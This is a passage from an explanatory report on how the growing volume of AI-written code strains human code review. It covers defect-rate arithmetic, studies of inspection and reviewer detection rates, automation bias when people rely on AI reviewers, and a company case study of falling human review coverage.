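share affected = 1 − (1 − vulnerabilities per line)^(number of lines)

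If code averages one vulnerability per 1,000 lines and vulnerabilities occur independently, the chance of finding at least one is 0.7% in a seven-line function, 15% in a 160-line file (the average length in Schreiber and Tippe's sample) and 39% in a 500-line change. Real vulnerabilities cluster, which makes these differences smaller, but rates per function and rates per file still aren't directly comparable.

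Vulnerability rates differ between studies even when measured per line of code. ChatGPT's Python had about 20 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the functions Cotroneo and colleagues tested and about 4 in the files Schreiber and Tippe tested. The two teams used scanners that detect different patterns. The functions were also unedited output, while the files held code that someone had chosen to keep and may have corrected or mixed with their own.

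The age of the models probably matters more for some defects than for others. Newer models have done little better than older ones on security in Veracode's tasks. But about 82% of the correctness issues that Liu and colleagues counted were undefined names, like the one in Firecrawl, and an agent that runs its own code before submitting it should catch many of those.

Human-written code in repositories is a poor baseline for judging AI-written code, partly because code is now often classed as human-written just because no tool left a signature. Developers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they give agents routine work and keep the delicate work themselves, the agents' code will look better than it would in a comparison on the same tasks, but it will look worse if they use agents mainly for quick prototypes.

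For code review, the most important limitation of the large repository scans is that they find only what an automated check can find. A team that runs good scanners before review will have dealt with many of these issues before a person reads the change. Reviewers are then left mostly with what scanners miss, such as code that runs without complaint but does the wrong thing. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, where a program does not do what it should, were one of the two most frequently reported kinds. The repository scans provide very little evidence of how often AI makes that kind of mistake.

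### How far the defect rate would have to fall

Even without an agreed rate, it is possible to work out how much cleaner AI-written code would have to be for reviewers to face no more defects than before. When the invented team goes from 100 changes a week to 300, its defects per change have to fall by two thirds, from one in every five changes to one in every 15, just to keep the number of arriving defects at 20 a week. In general:

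required fall = 1 − (1 ÷ growth in changes)

Here, growth means the new number of changes divided by the old number. Demirer and colleagues measured a 65% rise in pull requests for synchronous agents, which would require a 39% fall. Their cumulative figure, a rise of about 150%, would require a 60% fall.

These are reductions in defects per change. If changes also become longer, defects per line have to fall further. With three times as many changes, each twice as long, defects per line would have to fall by five sixths.

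Among these studies, the result closest to such an improvement comes from Cotroneo and colleagues, who found 57% fewer defects per function in ChatGPT's Python than in the human code. The difference falls to 22% without the rule about internal parts, and the same functions had 56% more vulnerabilities than the human code. Borg and colleagues found AI-written code roughly as maintainable as human code. If it also had the same defect rate, three times as many changes would bring three times as many defects.

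If AI-written code has more defects per change than human-written code, the number of defects grows faster than the number of changes. To illustrate with CodeRabbit's ratio, if agents wrote all 200 of the team's extra changes and those changes had 1.7 times as many defects each, they would add 68 defects a week to the original 20. The total of 88 would be more than four times as many as before.

If a team already relied on AI in 2025 and has tripled its output since, its models' failure rate would have to fall by two thirds to keep the number of flaws from rising. On Veracode's tasks, that would mean a drop from 45% to 15%. The average in 2026 was 44%, and the best new model still failed 32% of the time.

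## What reviewers catch and miss

The invented team's 50% detection rate was an assumption. Real rates are hard to measure because nobody knows how many defects an ordinary change contains. Researchers can count the defects that turn up later, or plant some and measure what share of them reviewers find. Many studies count only the defects that reviewers reported, which gives little indication of how many they missed.

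### Formal inspection

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), counted the errors that turned up later. In his procedure, about four people inspect a program's detailed design and then, once it is written, its code. A trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, leads the designer, the programmer and a tester. They each prepare alone, using a checklist and a ranked list of the most common errors from recent inspections. In the meeting they cover every instruction at least once and note errors without discussing how to fix them, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective. If the author then reworks more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

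The best-known result comes from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a 4,439-line program in 1975 and three to five people inspected it. The design and code inspections together found 38 errors per 1,000 lines. Later testing found another 8 per 1,000, and no more appeared in six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors.

The total excludes any error still hidden after six months, so the true rate may have been lower. The 82% also comes from one small program and includes errors that the inspectors caught in the design before anyone had written the code.

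Even so, 82% is almost exactly the detection rate the invented team needs once its changes triple. But at the rates Fagan recorded for the Aetna program, each participant would have spent about 6 hours on every 1,000 lines, counting preparation and meetings for both inspections. For a 200-line change, the participants together would spend 3.5 to 6 hours. The team's 60 hours would cover roughly 10 to 17 such changes a week.

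Fagan argued that inspection saved more than it cost, since fixing an error late could cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early. Aetna's program took 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, while the company's estimating software had predicted 62. That forecast is a weak comparison, because the two programmers may have been quick. A coding agent that can fix a bug in minutes weakens Fagan's argument for errors that testing would find anyway, but not for errors that reach customers.

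### Lighter reviews and faster reading

The most quoted limits on review size and speed come from data collected at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells a code review tool. The data cover 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, done by 50 developers over ten months. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that the reviews were lightweight, with no meetings, printouts or stopwatches.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the number of defects found per 1,000 lines fell sharply once a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear recommended 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum. It put the fastest sensible reading speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that reviewers who went faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably weren't looking at the code at all.

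If the hypothetical team's changes average 200 lines, a 30-minute review covers 400 lines an hour, which is within the recommended range. When the number of changes triples, the team must cut each review to 12 minutes, which raises the speed to 1,000 lines an hour.

These limits are uncertain because SmartBear counted only the defects that reviewers found. A large change might yield few defects per line because it contains few, for instance when it mostly moves old code around. A reviewer may also go quickly because the code is easy. The Cisco data can't support the popular claim that a careful review within these limits catches 70% to 90% of defects, since nobody knew how many defects the code contained. But reviewers also do better on smaller changes under controlled conditions, so the limits are probably right in direction even if the exact thresholds are wrong.

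There is less evidence on fatigue. SmartBear's one-hour limit on a review session comes from dividing 400 lines by a rate of 400 lines an hour, with support from other research on concentration. Fagan advised stopping after two hours because most teams found fewer errors beyond that point, and he reported that they recovered after a different activity. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) designed tools to counter decision fatigue, the decline in judgment that may follow many decisions in a row. They assumed that tired reviewers skip code and comment impulsively, and they tested whether people liked the tools but not whether people found more defects with them. None of these sources gives a detection rate for reviewers who have already reviewed many changes that day.

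### Why inspections should find more

The clearest difference between the Cisco reviews and the Aetna inspections is time. One Cisco reviewer reading 400 lines an hour spends 2.5 hours on 1,000 lines. The Aetna inspections took 18 to 30 person-hours for the same amount of code, which is 7 to 12 times as much time.

Fagan's inspectors could also compare the code with the design documents to find errors, which he defined as anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving its specified results. In a lightweight review, the reviewer sees the changed lines and a short description, and often has to work out what the author intended. She may also be checking the style, questioning the design and teaching a junior colleague.

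The two kinds of study also count defects differently, and there is no detection rate for Cisco to compare with Aetna's 82%. Inspection probably catches a larger share of defects, but we can't tell from these data how much larger, or how much of the advantage comes from the extra hours. Telling today's reviewers to be more careful would not give them Fagan's results.

### Few comments are about bugs

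Most defects that reviewers find do not affect how the software visibly behaves. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. About 75% were of this kind, and fixing them made the code easier to understand and change.

Review comments at Microsoft followed a similar pattern. Bird and Bacchelli sorted them by topic and found that code improvements were the largest group, well ahead of defects. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (2015), Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford reported that only about 15% of comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability.

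The title claims more than those percentages can show. They measure the share of comments that are about defects, which depends on how much else reviewers comment on, rather than the share of defects that reviewers find. Suppose the invented team's reviewers write three comments on each of their original 100 changes. They find 10 of the 20 defects, so only about 3% of their 300 comments are about defects, even though they caught half of them. If they stopped commenting on names and layout, the percentage would rise even if they found no more defects.

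The blog Entropic Thoughts defends review on these grounds, citing research in which reviewers found roughly six defects in the first hour, provided they read fewer than 50 lines in that hour. SmartBear's rule of thumb for Cisco was 15 an hour. The gap may well come from different definitions of a defect, since a count that includes confusing names will be much higher than one limited to malfunctions.

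In 2014, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied whether code that skips review has more defects after release, using three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimated that a component with low review coverage, meaning that few of its changes had been reviewed, had up to two additional defects. Low participation, where changes were reviewed with little discussion, was associated with up to five. If those estimates are right, formal approval alone is less useful than discussion of the code.

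The projects did not assign review at random, though. A component that gets little review may also have fewer maintainers, worse tests or a looming deadline. In 2015, Bavota and Russo acknowledged the link between coverage and later fixes but called the relationship between review and the introduction of bugs "largely unexplored".

### Reviewers who know what to look for

Researchers who plant a defect in code can tell whether reviewers missed it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people code that did not check its input properly, a common and fairly simple vulnerability. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers told those who missed the vulnerability that the code contained one. Many then found it, but 60 participants (41%) still did not.

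Braz and colleagues ran a second experiment, *Less is More* (2022), with 150 participants. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further improvement.

A reviewer's detection rate on the same code can therefore vary widely depending on what she is looking for. Many of the participants who missed the vulnerability knew enough to recognize it but weren't looking for it. Telling reviewers to look for vulnerabilities is easy, although the instruction may work better in a one-off experiment than when reviewers see it on every change.

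Most of the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey said their reviewing had shifted toward design and intent. If reviewers on teams that use AI are no longer looking for vulnerabilities, they may find far fewer of them and would have no reason to notice the drop.

### People checking AI-written code

Few experiments give people AI-written changes with known defects and count how many they find. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares its own survey with eight related studies. None of the outcomes it lists for them is the share of known defects that reviewers find in AI-written pull requests. Several of the studies are about writing code with AI, and one used labels on changes from a repair tool older than today's models.

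The closest experiment with a detection rate asked people to judge AI-written assertions rather than whole code changes. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and stops the program with an error if it isn't. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, a series of short functions. Each function came with an assertion about its result, written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, and participants had to decide whether the assertion was right.

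One function returned the elements that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The incorrect assertion built a list to compare with the result but did not remove repeats, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it would have rejected the correct answer, [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed anything wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

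Across all 26 functions, participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. They took 123 seconds on average to catch an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted who would do well.

The participants caught 49% of the wrong assertions, but they also rejected 26% of the correct ones. About half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong. If only one in five were wrong, a reviewer with the same rates who read 100 assertions would catch about 10 of the 20 wrong ones and reject about 21 of the 80 correct ones. About two thirds of her objections would be mistaken, and an author who kept receiving such objections might reasonably start to ignore them.

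These numbers don't transfer directly to reviewing pull requests. A short function with one assertion leaves out most of the context a reviewer normally has, and models have improved a lot since GPT-4. The experiment also included no human-written assertions, so it can't show that AI's mistakes are harder to spot than people's.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that contractors paid to review model-written code at OpenAI caught fewer bugs than AI models the researchers had trained to criticize code. But the code came from requests to an AI assistant, so the contractors lacked a colleague's familiarity with a shared codebase.

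Two studies from 2026 looked at how developers check code as they write it with AI, before anyone else reviews it. *From Preventive to Reactive* observed 14 coding sessions, in which only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One noticed that the AI had taken the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the secure session, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were any more security concerns. The remaining 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that had unaddressed vulnerabilities.

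In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew the researchers would evaluate security, but nobody wrote a fully secure program either way. Many did not realize their program was insecure. Reviewers of such code can't assume the author has already dealt with its vulnerabilities.

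### Is AI-written code harder to check?

Plausible arguments point both ways, but researchers have tested few of them on people reviewing AI-written changes.

| Claim | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Harder, because fluent code hides mistakes | No comparison with the same mistakes in human-written code |
| Harder, because changes are larger | The effect of size, but on human-written code |
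| Harder, because no author can explain the reasoning | Surveys only |
| Easier, because the code is simple and uniform | How easily developers can extend it, but not how well they review it |
| Easier, because it comes with tests | Whether people can judge AI-written assertions |
| Easier, because an agent can answer questions | Whether written explanations help people judge assertions |

The fluency argument is that reviewers slow down when code is clumsy, but AI can write wrong code that looks tidy. The assertion that fooled 90% of participants fits this description, but people also write plausible mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who thought most bugs in AI-written code were easy to spot. The hard ones were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the mistakes developers make themselves.

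The size of pull requests is the best-supported reason to expect reviewers to struggle with AI-generated code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the additional pull requests that came with AI were larger than earlier ones, and more of them were features and bug fixes instead of routine changes. The experiments and the Cisco data suggest that reviewers would catch a smaller share of the defects in these larger pull requests, unless something about AI-written code offsets the effect of size.

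Simpler code might be easier to review. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 385 participants, in which reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the surrounding code was complex. Telling them that a revision came from AI had no clear effect. Cotroneo and colleagues found AI-written functions simpler and more repetitive than human ones, which should make them easier to review. But they also found more unused code and leftover debugging values, and Gao and colleagues note that AI-written code often departs from a team's naming and style. The professional developers in an experiment by Borg and colleagues extended AI-assisted code about as easily as other code, so it can't have been much harder to read, at least for that one program.

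A common worry is that AI-written code has no clear author. Among the 239 practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 29% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, against 15% for a human-written one. Having an author may also help catch defects before review. In about 15% of the reviews in the Cisco study, the author had annotated the change before anyone else read it, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while explaining the code. An agent can annotate every change, but its notes will have the same benefit only if writing them leads it to find and fix mistakes.

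Attached tests help when they pass or fail for the right reasons, and someone has to judge whether they do. Assertions state a test's expected result, so Kaufman and Murali's findings suggest that reviewers may accept a bad test about half the time. Kaufman and Murali did not study whether changes with tests are easier to review overall.

In the same experiment, an agent's explanations brought no overall improvement, even when they matched the assertion exactly, so they may not be a good substitute for asking the author. Explanations that left out a condition made people less accurate than exact ones did, yet more confident than having no explanation at all (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). Participants could only read these comments, though, and a reviewer who can question an agent may do better. The participant who asked the AI about further security concerns learned of one they had not considered,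 a weakness to denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic.

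## Automation bias in code review

How many problems a reviewer finds may also depend on what she thinks a machine has already checked. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without adequate checking, or to assume nothing is wrong because the system flagged nothing. Researchers described it in pilots and plant operators long before AI systems began commenting on or approving pull requests. The evidence from code review is more limited, and discussions of it often fail to distinguish between distrust of code labeled as AI-written, reliance on an AI reviewer's comments, and haste when there are too many changes to read.

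### Watching a machine that usually works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by in case it failed. Companies had installed the computer because it did the job better than the operator, yet they asked the operator to check its work. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". Even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour, and operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

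People who supervise automation lose their skills without practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned the process by running it manually, and Bainbridge reported concern that later generations would not have that knowledge. Developers who wrote code for years before they began supervising agents may be in a similar position. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reviewers supervise AI agents and keep the key decisions. This resembles the arrangement Bainbridge criticized, and the paper lists automation bias among the proposal's open problems.

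In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and they are hard to avoid when the problem is rare. Suppose an AI reviewer raises an alarm on 80% of changes that contain a vulnerability and 10% of those that don't. If 20 changes in every 100 contain one, two thirds of the alarms are correct. If only 2 in 100 do, about six alarms in seven are false, and developers have some reason to stop reading them. Among the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 45% frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had not interacted with, and 23% sometimes saw comments go unanswered when they thought a reply was necessary.

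### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Misuse can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong advice from the system, as when a reviewer accepts an AI reviewer's faulty fix. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the system did not report it, as when a reviewer merges a faulty change because the AI reviewer made no comments.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong advice. In a simulated cockpit, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave wrong advice on another 6. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the other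 instruments were always right.

Participants with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce, while participants without an aid missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong recommendations, and only one person followed none. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was really 94%, so people can rely heavily on a system they don't especially trust.

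Even so, the aid helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Participants with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed. An aid that failed on roughly a fifth of the events would have had no net benefit if people had relied on it just as much.

Automation bias could be stronger or weaker in code review than in the students' task. The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, whereas a reviewer has to read and understand the code, which takes much longer. But a reviewer does not have to steer at the same time and may know the code well.

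Rare failures encourage both errors because they make checking seem pointless. If an AI reviewer overlooks a serious defect in one change out of 200, someone who checks them all will find no missed serious defect in the other 199. Time pressure adds to the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of both experts and novices, and simple practice did not fix it. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task. The invented team has 12 minutes per change, so its reviewers would be tempted to stop reading when the AI reviewer flagged nothing.

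### When a label credits AI with the code

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, found that reviewers spent more time on code they thought AI had written. If reviewers generally trusted AI too much, they might spend less time on such code. The 32 participants worked at 20 software organizations and had an average of seven years of industry experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file.

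In two of the files, a highlighted label attributed one or two passages to a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI and gave the prompt supposedly used to generate them. People had actually written all the code. Some participants saw each passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

An eye tracker recorded how long participants looked at each passage and how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming. Participants looked at labeled passages for longer, especially the more complex ones. The label added about 5 seconds to the usual 15 on one six-line passage and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage, but it made little difference on very short passages. The length of the jumps did not change, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that participants read labeled and unlabeled passages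 equally thoroughly.

That interpretation depends on a rough measure. The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs. Participants may also have spent some of the time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they used in their review.

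The label also changed what some participants looked for. Twenty of the 32 said they applied the same criteria to all the code. Among the other 12, those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors from it and concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Trust in AI could therefore make a reviewer more likely to miss a logical error even if she spends as long on the code.

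In an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Bertram and colleagues, reviewers shifted their gaze from code to tests when they believed a machine had written the patch. That may be sensible if the tests are good. In Singh and colleagues' larger experiment, an AI label had no clear effect on reviewers' decisions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of online discussions among practitioners, proposes that skepticism makes reviews deeper and more effective but slower. This fits the longer viewing times, though the study uses what people say about their reviews, not a count of defects found.

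These studies give little reason to think that labeling code as AI-generated makes reviewers careless. But the extra attention reviewers give labeled code might fade on a team where nearly every change has the label.

### Starting from an AI reviewer's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested what happens when a reviewer begins with a machine's findings. They planted 48 issues, from misleading documentation to logic bugs, in Java and Python versions of six small programs. Then 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals, completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

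- The reviewer started from scratch.
- The reviewer started from a review by GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add more.
- The reviewer started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written it themselves but told participants that it was automatically generated.

| Result | From scratch | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
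| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Reviewer's confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, which made their reviews longer, but they found no more of the planted issues than people working alone. Two other developers rated the planted issues an average of 2.2 out of 3 for severity and GPT-4's additional ones 1.6, so the longer reviews mostly added minor points.

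Developers working alone found half of the planted issues, and GPT-4's reviews included 42% on average. If developers given those reviews had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only about 50%. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first, could explain the gap. But GPT-4 may have found the easy issues and left hard ones that developers working alone would also have missed, so 71% is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

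The locations of the comments are better evidence of anchoring. Without a supplied review, different developers commented on different parts of the same program, but with one, they mostly commented on the lines it had flagged. If a team assigns two people to a risky change and both follow the same AI comments, the second person adds less. However, the researchers recorded where developers commented, not where they looked, so some may have read the rest of the program and found nothing worth mentioning.

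People's comments can steer reviewers as well. Spadini and colleagues ran an experiment with 85 participants and found that existing review comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Fregnan and colleagues found that reviewers were also more likely to notice a bug in a file that appeared early. An AI reviewer may be unusual mainly because a team can show its comments on every change before anyone starts reading.

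The supplied reviews did not save time. The average times in the table rose, though not significantly in statistical terms. Even developers with the complete review had to read each comment and check it against the code. Bainbridge described a similar result from 1980, in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

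Confidence did not change significantly either. In the well-known study *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, first released in 2022, Perry and colleagues found that people writing code with an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex produced less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. That model is now obsolete, and the participants were writing code, not reviewing someone else's. The 2026 experiment with GitHub Copilot showed that misplaced confidence persists with newer tools, but it is less clear that AI causes it.

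Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may have been too small to detect real differences. They estimate that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the chance of finding a planted issue, but the margin of error is wide enough for the review to have halved or doubled the odds. Today's AI reviewers use much newer models, so the experiment is also a poor guide to how many defects people find with them. A better AI reviewer leaves fewer defects for people to miss, but Bainbridge's argument implies that people will also check its work less.

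A direct replication would help, but none seems to have appeared. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares comments by people and ChatGPT but does not repeat the experiment. It describes the reviews supplied in that experiment as counterproductive, which is a little too strong, since developers found the same share of planted issues with GPT-4's review as without it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among the questions that need controlled and field studies.

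### Too many changes

A tired or hurried reviewer may read carelessly even if she distrusts AI and has no AI comments to follow. This would happen with human-written code too, so it isn't automation bias in itself, though haste makes relying on a machine more tempting. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* complain of review fatigue, and one called reviewing 5,000 lines of AI-generated code after the fact "miserable". In Newman and colleagues' survey, 46% of respondents often worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower. Neither source measures whether tired reviewers miss more defects.

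Silent approvals (approvals without any comment) have grown at one software company as AI use has spread. They are easy to count, but a correct change needs no comment, so the increase does not by itself show that reviewers have stopped paying attention.

Suppose reviewers comment only when they find a defect, and no change has more than one defect. The table shows how the same rise in approvals without comments could come from cleaner code or from worse reviewing.

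| Per 100 changes | Defects | Detection rate | Silent approvals | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 50% | 90 | 10 |
| Cleaner code | 10 | 50% | 95 | 5 |
| Less careful reviewers | 20 | 25% | 95 | 15 |

To find out which has happened, a team has to count the defects that reviewers missed or plant some deliberately. Review time helps less, because a short review may mean the change was simple.

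Even if a team proved that its detection rate had fallen, it would need to compare similar changes under the same workload, with and without an AI reviewer, to show that automation bias was the cause.

### Remedies

Developers in a study by Newman and colleagues reported overreliance as one of several severe problems with AI review. They offered helpful strategies for the others, such as imprecise or badly presented comments, but none for overreliance. Some interviewees avoided agentic review.

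Warning people that a system makes mistakes does not seem to be enough, since Skitka's participants were warned. Explaining the system's output may not help much either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 199-person experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance. Cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and form their own deliberate judgment, reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. The experiment was not about software review, so the effect may not carry over.

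Forcing reviewers to pause becomes less useful if they learn to get through the pause without thinking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may enter meaningless text to satisfy a required field. Bainbridge had noticed the same weakness in the written logs companies used to keep operators attentive, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking for a written judgment probably makes more sense on large or risky changes than on every small one.

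Tufano and colleagues recommend that the reviewer read the change before seeing the AI's comments. She then can't anchor on them during her first reading, and the AI may still find something she missed. They did not test this, and they don't expect it to save time. The approach might fail under pressure if reviewers rush the first reading because they know a second check is coming.

Jetzen and colleagues tested several aids to careful reviewing, with only eight participants across all their tests. In one early test, everyone used a guided tour of the code change, built from its author's comments, and nobody skipped any code. The tour might also have biased the reviewers' own comments, but the researchers did not measure this.

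The largest measured improvement came from a study without AI, in which Braz and colleagues asked reviewers to focus on security. A team using an AI reviewer could try the same thing by giving the human reviewer a specific question to answer, such as whether one customer could see another's bills. The human would still have to find the answer if the AI reviewer flagged nothing, though nobody seems to have tested whether this reduces automation bias.

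## How companies absorb the review load

Two large studies from 2026 measured how companies respond when AI gives them more changes to review, and their results appear to conflict. At one company, people reviewed a shrinking share of changes and commented on fewer of them. Across several hundred other firms, reviews took longer and drew more comments.

### One company that set out to double its output

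He and colleagues studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. The company did not limit their spending on AI tools. It gave the researchers its records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, along with logs of who had used AI tools and when. The company took no part in the analysis.

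The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-authored work. To estimate how much of the rise was due to AI, the researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison with colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Reviewers had to deal with every extra change, whatever its cause.

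The company's total number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The number of lines per reviewer grew about 2.3 times based on the average change length, or 3.5 times based on the median.

The share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while AI review coverage rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, those with at least one human-written comment, fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

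These percentages are shares of a total that tripled, so the counts look different. The table converts them to counts, starting from 100 changes in early 2025 and assuming the earlier percentages apply to that period.

| What people did with the change | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
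| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| All changes | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |

People at the company were therefore commenting on about two thirds more changes than before. But there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on only about 10% more on average. This fits the researchers' finding that the median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had a fixed amount of time for changes that needed discussion. Or AI reviewers may have dealt with the small faults that people used to comment on, in which case some of the lost comments mattered little.

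The changes that people did discuss moved slowly. He and colleagues tracked the time from a change's first commit to its merge. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged changes took more than about 66 hours. That figure then fell because fewer changes received a substantive review, not because reviewers had caught up. Among changes that did receive one, the slowest tenth took more than 114 hours at the peak and still took more than about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Towards the end of the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

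The researchers also compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After June 2025, AI-authored changes waited about 15% longer for a first human review and then took about 20% longer to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers engaged with them more. That seems reasonable, although the AI-authored changes may also have been harder in ways their length does not capture. Both kinds were equally likely to get a human review, so the company's reviewers were evidently not singling out AI-written code for less attention. Human review declined for both kinds of change.

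### What reverts miss

If all this had let many more defects through, one might expect more reverts. The share of changes that were reverts declined slightly instead.

Developers revert a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that reverting is the best remedy, so an undiscovered vulnerability doesn't lead to a revert. If a defect surfaces after two months, the change may be impossible to revert cleanly because other code now depends on it, so a developer writes a fix instead. When an agent can write the fix in minutes, developers may prefer fixing to reverting even for a defect they find the same day.

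The invented team's revert rate could fall even as its escaped defects grew fivefold. Suppose it used to merge 100 changes a week and let 10 defects escape, reverting one of them and fixing the others. Its revert rate was 1%. Now it merges 300 changes a week, reads only a third of them and lets 50 defects escape. Agents have made fixes so easy that it reverts only one escaped defect in 20, which is 2.5 reverts for every 300 changes, or about 0.8%.

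A revert rate can also stay low because the number of changes has grown. The company had 3.1 times as many changes and reverted only a slightly smaller share of them, so it was probably reverting more than twice as many a month as before.

In the study, AI-authored changes were less likely to be reverts of earlier changes. This comparison does not measure how often people later reverted AI-authored changes.

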